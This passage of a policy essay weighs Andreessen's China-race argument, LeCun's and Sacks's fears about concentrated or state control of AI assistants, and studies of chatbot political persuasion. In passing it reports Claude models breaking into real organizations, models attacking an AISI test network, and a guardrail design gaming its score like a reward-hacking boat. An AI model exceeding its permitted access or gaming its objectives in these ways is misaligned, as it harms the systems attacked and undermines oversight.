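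The controls may be becoming less effective. AEI, a conservative think tank, writes that a Chinese developer released a model in June 2026 that may match Anthropic's Mythos in cybersecurity and was reportedly trained on Chinese chips. Neither claim is certain, but even the more cautious estimates support Andreessen's belief that China is a serious competitor.

They also undermine his remedy. Andreessen himself observes that once one company shows something can be done, others seem to catch up fairly easily, even with far fewer resources. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers. If each American advance reaches China within months, racing faster speeds up both countries and leaves the gap about the same.

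### Surveillance exports

The Chinese government certainly uses AI to control its population, as Pope feared governments would. But Andreessen's "full stop" is an exaggeration. In the podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, Kyle Chan of Brookings says that China focuses on practical uses of AI, for example to make up for a shortage of workers.

The prediction about exports holds up well. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found in 2019 that Chinese companies had supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries, and American companies to 32. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import facial recognition AI from China, particularly in years of unrest. It found no such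 pattern in imports of American AI.

These figures don't show that Beijing planned the trade. Some of the sellers are private companies, and a government that fears protesters can decide to monitor them without China's prompting. But the people under surveillance are no better off if the sellers' motive was profit.

The exports don't support the claim that America can prevent them by building better models. Chinese companies were selling these systems years before China had a competitive chatbot. A police force that wants to recognize faces or search private messages needs something cheap and good enough, and Chinese open models already qualify. Sanctions on the sellers would do more to prevent the exports than extending America's lead in language models by a few months. Andreessen's plan would make matters slightly worse, because he wants no legal barriers to open-source AI, and the Chinese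 police can download American models too.

### Political influence through models

Andreessen's firm, a16z, has a better argument that leadership in models matters politically. Its *Ben Horowitz* (2026) warns that the weights of Chinese models contain values that will shape how billions of devices treat subjects from free speech to the Tiananmen Square massacre. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's findings on censorship in Chinese models support this concern. A student in Nairobi who uses a free Chinese model might never learn that it omits information.

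But users of open weights can change them. In early 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions about topics that the Chinese government censors, and released the result. Most people will never retrain a model, so the original values still matter, but a foreign government or local company can retrain one for them.

A closed model gives its home country much more power over foreign users than an open one does. When Washington restricted the export of Anthropic's models in June 2026, every foreign customer learned that the US government could cut off their access. At almost the same time, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot released very capable open models. NCUSCR points to a conflict in American strategy, which aims to spread American AI widely while restricting the best of it. For a company in Brazil or Indonesia, a slightly worse model that nobody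 can withdraw may be the safer choice.

### Inventing AI and putting it to use

Narayanan has said that the arms-race framing "verges on absurd". His theory of slow adoption would explain this view. If institutions take decades to reorganize around AI, a country that gets a model six months early gains very little.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain economic power from a major technology mainly by spreading it through their economies, and that inventing it first matters less. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers, who brought machine production to one industry after another. In the 1980s, Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans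 expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, Ding argues, because American businesses made wider use of computers.

Ding's argument supports the part of Andreessen's plan that calls for driving AI into the economy "as fast and hard as we possibly can", but it gives much less support to his opposition to safety rules for developers. In the February interview on The a16z Show, Andreessen says he found ChatGPT a wonderfully patient doctor when he had food poisoning, then complains that the law doesn't allow an AI to be a doctor. If Ding is right, a rule like that could set the United States back more than a safety test that delays a new model by three months.

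The historical cases are a limited guide because AI, unlike chemicals or memory chips, might speed up research on its own successors enough to turn a short lead into a large one. A lead of a few months also matters more in hacking or war than in an economy. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, who works at Anthropic, separates the race to build the best models from the races to spread them around the world and to put them to use, both in the economy and in national security. Andreessen mostly treats these as one race, so he doesn't ask what to do when winning one means losing another, as with the export controls on Anthropic's models.

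### Slowing down with a rival close behind

By 2026, Andreessen's last step had become a standard argument, even among people who fear AI much more than he does. Thompson (2026) writes in *How China Thinks About AI* that he often hears that America ought to slow down before it loses control of AI, but can't unless China does, and China won't. He adds that many who say this first admit they aren't experts on China.

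If American developers cut their pace in half while Chinese developers continued at full speed, the American lead would shrink by half a month every month. A three-month lead would last six months, and an eight-month lead would last sixteen. If tighter chip controls also slowed Chinese developers by a quarter, those periods would double to twelve and thirty-two months. The lead would last even longer if Chinese developers depend on distilling American models, because they would have fewer new models to learn from.

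Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed something like this in September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei argued the industry must slow itself down. He also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad. China's commerce ministry responded angrily.

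The proposal shows that the United States can slow down, at least for a while, without giving China the lead. But it would also make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate, because a government that thinks its rival is trying to hold it back will be less willing to agree to one. A slowdown of more than a year or two would probably need that agreement. Andreessen is therefore right that a long slowdown by the United States alone would give China the lead, but mostly wrong about a short one.

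### Andreessen's financial interest

Andreessen would profit if governments followed his advice. His firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023, according to a count by the technology publication The Information, cited in TIME. In January 2026, he said the firm was investing aggressively in every AI strategy with a plausible chance of working. He also has official influence. CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026) lists him as a member of the president's council of advisers on science and technology.

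In his essay, Andreessen writes that anyone who takes a salary or grants to spread panic about AI is "probably a Bootlegger". Jacobs points out that Andreessen never applies this test to himself. By the same standard, an investor who profits when AI companies grow quickly and argues that they must do so to save the West is a bootlegger too.

But Andreessen also says that identifying people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments deserve an answer. He is right, and this applies to his own arguments too. His investments are a good reason to be careful with claims he supports only with his own confidence, such as that AI can't pursue goals or that defenders will win. They don't affect how good Chinese models are or how much surveillance technology China exports.

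## LeCun and Sacks: control of AI by a few companies or by the state

Andreessen predicted that AI would become the control layer for everything, so he cared a great deal about who decides what it may say. Yann LeCun and David Sacks rank control over what AI says as the top risk. Both expect people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and both think an AI takeover is unlikely. LeCun mostly fears that a handful of companies will control the assistants, while Sacks mostly fears that governments will.

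### LeCun's "digital diet"

In a post on X on October 29, 2023, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would shut out competitors. If governments regulated open-source AI out of existence, he wrote, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would "control people's entire digital diet", as quoted by DailyAI. In a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else" (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Few risk rankings are that explicit, though he gave no probability.

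LeCun made the case again at the United Nations in 2026, after leaving Meta to start a company. Belshaw (2026) published a transcript in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. LeCun said that people with a question already ask an assistant instead of looking for a primary source. He expects them to wear smart glasses with an assistant that hears what they hear all day and eventually sees what they see. He argued that no AI system is unbiased, so if a few companies supply all the assistants, their biases will shape what everyone learns about politics, history and other cultures. He thinks people need many different assistants for the same reason they need many different newspapers.

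Concentrated control of AI can go wrong without any plot. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated topics. The company blamed an employee's unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. People noticed because the answers were absurd, but a change that slightly favored one side of a tax debate might have gone unnoticed for months.

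LeCun's remedy is an open model that anyone, including governments, companies and charities, can adapt for their own users. Most countries can't afford to build a leading model alone, so he helped start Project Tapestry, in which many partners train one together. Each partner trains a copy on its own text and computers, and shares only the resulting weights. The project combines the weights into a common model, and the partners repeat the process. India, for example, could use its archives to improve the common model without handing them over.

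LeCun had an obvious interest in this argument while he worked at Meta, which gave away its models. But he says his attempt to get Meta's leaders to support such a project "didn't quite fly", and he has kept making the argument since he left.

### Why LeCun expects AI to obey

In 2023, LeCun called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He thinks intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate, and that developers can give AI something like moral character.

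He has proposed a design for this in which the machine would use a model of the world to predict the result of each possible action. It would then score each result on how well it accomplishes the task and whether it violates guardrails its developers built in. A user could change the task but not the guardrails, so no prompt could override them.

Belshaw, in *AI, domination, and moral character*, finds the claim about moral character "laughable" because people get around the safeguards of language models so easily. LeCun can answer that this is a flaw of language models, which he wants to replace. But in his design, a guardrail against harming people works only if the machine can recognize harm, which it has to learn from examples. If it fails to recognize some kind of harm, it will choose plans that cause that harm whenever they score well, much as the boat-racing program circled for points.

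LeCun also thinks today's models aren't very smart. He told the UN audience that they are smart only in coding and mathematics, where they can invent new things "a little bit". He was right to make an exception for mathematics, but he understated the models' ability there. Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct. His exception for coding weakens his argument, because coding includes breaking into computers.

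### Sacks's "Orwellian AI"

Sacks held the informal title of White House AI and crypto czar when he gave his best-known account of the danger, in a podcast episode that a16z's *David Sacks* (2025) dates to November 3. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2025), he was a special government employee, a temporary position with looser ethics rules and a limit of 130 days a year.

In the transcript in StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026), Sacks says people should worry less about *The Terminator* than about George Orwell's *1984*. He describes "Orwellian AI" as AI that lies to people and rewrites history to suit whoever is in power. As AI becomes the main way people get information online, he expects those in power to use it for censorship. He also says an AI personal assistant will know everything about its user, which would make it an ideal tool for government surveillance. He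 calls this "by far the biggest risk of AI".

Sacks stepped down as czar in March 2026 and became co-chair of the president's science council, according to Reuters, but he has kept to this view. In May, when Pope Leo XIV called for more political involvement in AI, Sacks asked how anyone could stop a government with sweeping power over AI from using it to censor and spy on citizens. He called this "the real alignment problem", according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), an advocacy group that agrees with him.

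In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the big AI companies, and Trump spoke favorably of a public stake. Sacks replied that AI under government control "won't just moderate posts; it will curate reality" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). He thought a government could make people's benefits depend on approved behavior. He added that America wouldn't have won the AI race if it beat China but ended up with a Chinese-style social credit system.

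That last remark helps explain an apparent contradiction. Basu (2026) writes in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* that Sacks helped build Trump's AI policy around China as the overriding threat. If China is to be feared for how its government treats people, an American government that did the same would be just as bad. In practice, Sacks uses both fears to oppose regulation, so he hasn't had to choose between them. When the White House considered a 90-day government review of new models in 2026, he helped persuade Trump to weaken it, partly by arguing that the delay would help China.

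His reasons for discounting takeover resemble Andreessen's. In the 2025 interview, he said that AI doesn't set its own objectives, and that people have to tell it what to do and check the result. He also said that if AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, he would have expected one company's model to pull far ahead of the others, and he pointed out that none had.

The point about competition was fair. But the Claude models that broke into real organizations in 2026 were also pursuing a task that people had given them. Sacks said that nobody can predict much beyond five or ten years, so his ranking is about the near future. Someone who accepts that ranking could still worry more about takeover in the 2040s.

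### From anti-discrimination rules to censorship

Sacks's main example of how regulation leads to Orwellian AI is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. He argues that under such a law, a developer may be liable if its model's output puts a protected group at a disadvantage, even if the output is accurate. Because the developer can't foresee every use of its model, it trains the model to avoid or distort any answer that might cause trouble, even without a government order to do so.

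This could happen, since companies that fear lawsuits often become too cautious. But Colorado's 2024 law covers AI that plays a substantial part in decisions such as hiring and lending. It doesn't regulate what a chatbot tells a student about the American Revolution. The law might make an employer's screening tool less accurate, which would be a real harm, but far less serious than the state control of information in *1984*.

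His other example is Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 drew people such as George Washington as Black. Sacks links this to the Biden administration's promotion of diversity in AI, but no law required such images. Google explained that it had tuned the image generator to show a range of people and had not accounted for requests where that made no sense. Within days of the first complaints, it stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. So Sacks's favorite example of AI rewriting history, which is also the most famous, illustrates the danger LeCun describes, in which a company's choices affect everyone who uses its product.

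By September 2026, Sacks was accusing another group, activists, of planning to put "unfireable EA minders" (EA stands for effective altruism) inside every AI company (Sacks 2026, *This is Trust & Safety 2.0*). He expects the minders to censor AI as he thinks content moderators censored social media. Whether they could would depend on their powers. An outside evaluator who tests whether a model will help make a bioweapon can't change what it says about immigration, but one who could block a release for vaguely defined "societal harm" might be able to. Pope draws the same distinction when he asks for narrow, measurable safety rules.

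### How much a biased assistant can change minds

LeCun and Sacks both assume that assistants can shape what people believe. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested this before the 2024 American election by having people discuss the candidates with a chatbot. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale, several times the effect earlier studies had found for campaign videos. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shift was around 10 points.

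Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran much larger experiments for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, with 19 models, about 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Extra training in persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual helped much less, so a company or government wouldn't need a file on each user. The changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

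In both studies, researchers had told the models to persuade, which an ordinary assistant isn't supposed to do. Fisher and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to LeCun's worry in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They gave models a liberal or conservative slant and let people use them while forming opinions on obscure political topics or dividing up a city budget. People moved toward the model's slant even when it went against their own party. We would expect the largest effect on obscure topics, because few people have firm views on them, but voters have to decide many things they know little about.

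None of these experiments shows what years of daily use would do. Small slants might add up, or people might learn to discount an assistant they think is biased, as many do with newspapers. Still, the experiments are good evidence that the power LeCun and Sacks fear is real.

The effect of that power on a country depends on how many different assistants people use. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 million voters rely on AI and that each assistant moves 2 percent of its users toward its slant. If they all use the same one, 2 million voters move in the same direction. If they are split equally among five assistants, three slanted one way and two the other, 1.2 million move one way and 800,000 the other, a net shift of 400,000. Variety therefore protects the country as a whole even if every assistant is biased. It protects less well if people choose assistants that already agree with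 them, because those people may become more extreme.

### How many assistants there are

In the 2025 interview, Sacks called the market "hyper-competitive" because five large companies kept overtaking each other. Companies can compete on quality even in a very concentrated market. American antitrust agencies measure concentration by adding the squares of each company's percentage market share, and they consider a market highly concentrated if the total is above 1,800. Five companies with 20 percent each would score 2,000, and one company with 60 percent and four with 10 percent each would score 4,000.

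The real market is probably less even than five equal shares. In October 2025, OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, and Google reported 650 million monthly users for the Gemini app. Weekly and monthly figures aren't comparable, and many people use both apps, but both companies had very large audiences. Sacks worried "a little bit" that the market might shrink to a monopoly or duopoly, and said he didn't know what to do about it.

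This supports LeCun's fear but undercuts part of his explanation. He warned that a few companies would control people's information if regulation destroyed open-source AI. Regulation hasn't destroyed it, and good open-weight models follow the best closed ones within a year, yet most people still use assistants from a few big companies. Those companies can afford to give away a good product, and some can put it on phones and in search engines people already use.

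LeCun's favorite precedent also shows that people can use an open platform and still get their information through one company's product. He compares open AI to Linux, as Andreessen does, and mentions that most phones run an open-source operating system. That system, Android, is open, but Google still made its own search engine the default on most Android phones. In 2024 an American judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly through deals that secured this kind of default.

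Open models make it much easier to offer an alternative, because a newspaper or university can build an assistant without spending billions on training. But LeCun also needs people to use these alternatives. Rules that let users choose their default assistant might help with that more than another open model would.

### What openness does about governments

Sacks also supports open-source AI, which he calls "synonymous with freedom", because people can run a model on their own computers, out of reach of large corporations and a "deep state" working with them. He is thinking of the social media companies that removed posts after pressure from officials.

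His example shows how closely the two dangers are connected. A government that wants to change what people read can do so more easily by phoning five companies than by finding thousands of people who run their own models. The concentrated market LeCun warns about would therefore make Sacks's Orwellian state easier to create, so someone who fears that state has good reason to care about the market too.

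Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes the AI industry, thinks Sacks gets the solution "exactly backwards". In reply to Sacks's post about the pope, Marcus asked whether the country isn't already leaving unelected companies with the power to censor and surveil people. He also asked about companies that the government punishes for refusing to help with its surveillance. This description fits the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier in 2026, when the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans.

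Marcus has a point on both counts. Keeping safety regulators weak doesn't address a company's own biases or stop a government from using its power as a customer. Sacks could reply that companies have competitors and can't imprison anyone, which is a good reason to fear the state more. But limits on what the government itself may do with AI, like the ban on mass censorship that Pope proposes, would address that fear much better than blocking pre-release reviews of dangerous models.

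LeCun's plan could give governments control of AI, a problem Sacks would recognize. LeCun wants governments to support Project Tapestry and to adapt the shared model to their own people's values. He says its first workshop drew participants from the European Union, India and Japan, but also from Vietnam, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, where governments restrict the press. Such a government could turn a free, excellent model into a national assistant that never criticizes the government. Citizens could adapt the model too, as LeCun would say, but only where the police allow it.

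Open release also helps criminals and terrorists. LeCun told the UN that people greatly exaggerate this danger, and he compared restricting AI to restricting the printing press in the fifteenth century, calling it "medieval obscurantism". The comparison works much better for a model that only answers questions than for one that can act on its own. A person has to carry out the instructions in a book on burglary, but the models that took over AISI's test network carried out the whole attack themselves.

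### A government's definition of neutral AI

On July 23, 2025, while Sacks was czar, Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and it gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models shouldn't favor. A company that breaks these terms can lose its contract and have to pay the cost of removing its model.

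The order is much milder than the censorship Sacks fears. It applies only to what the government buys, and a government may reasonably refuse to pay for a model that distorts history. China's rules go much further and require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values".

But Sacks's own argument about Colorado applies here. A company can't know in advance which answers about race or sex an official will call ideological, so it has a reason to make its model cautious. Training separate models for the government and the public is expensive, so the public could end up with the same cautious model. A later administration could also keep the order's wording but replace its example of dogma with something Sacks believes.

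One part of the order carries less of this risk. It lets companies show they comply by disclosing the instructions they give their models and other documentation. If companies had to publish those instructions, users could look for a slant themselves, and no official would have to decide which answers are neutral.
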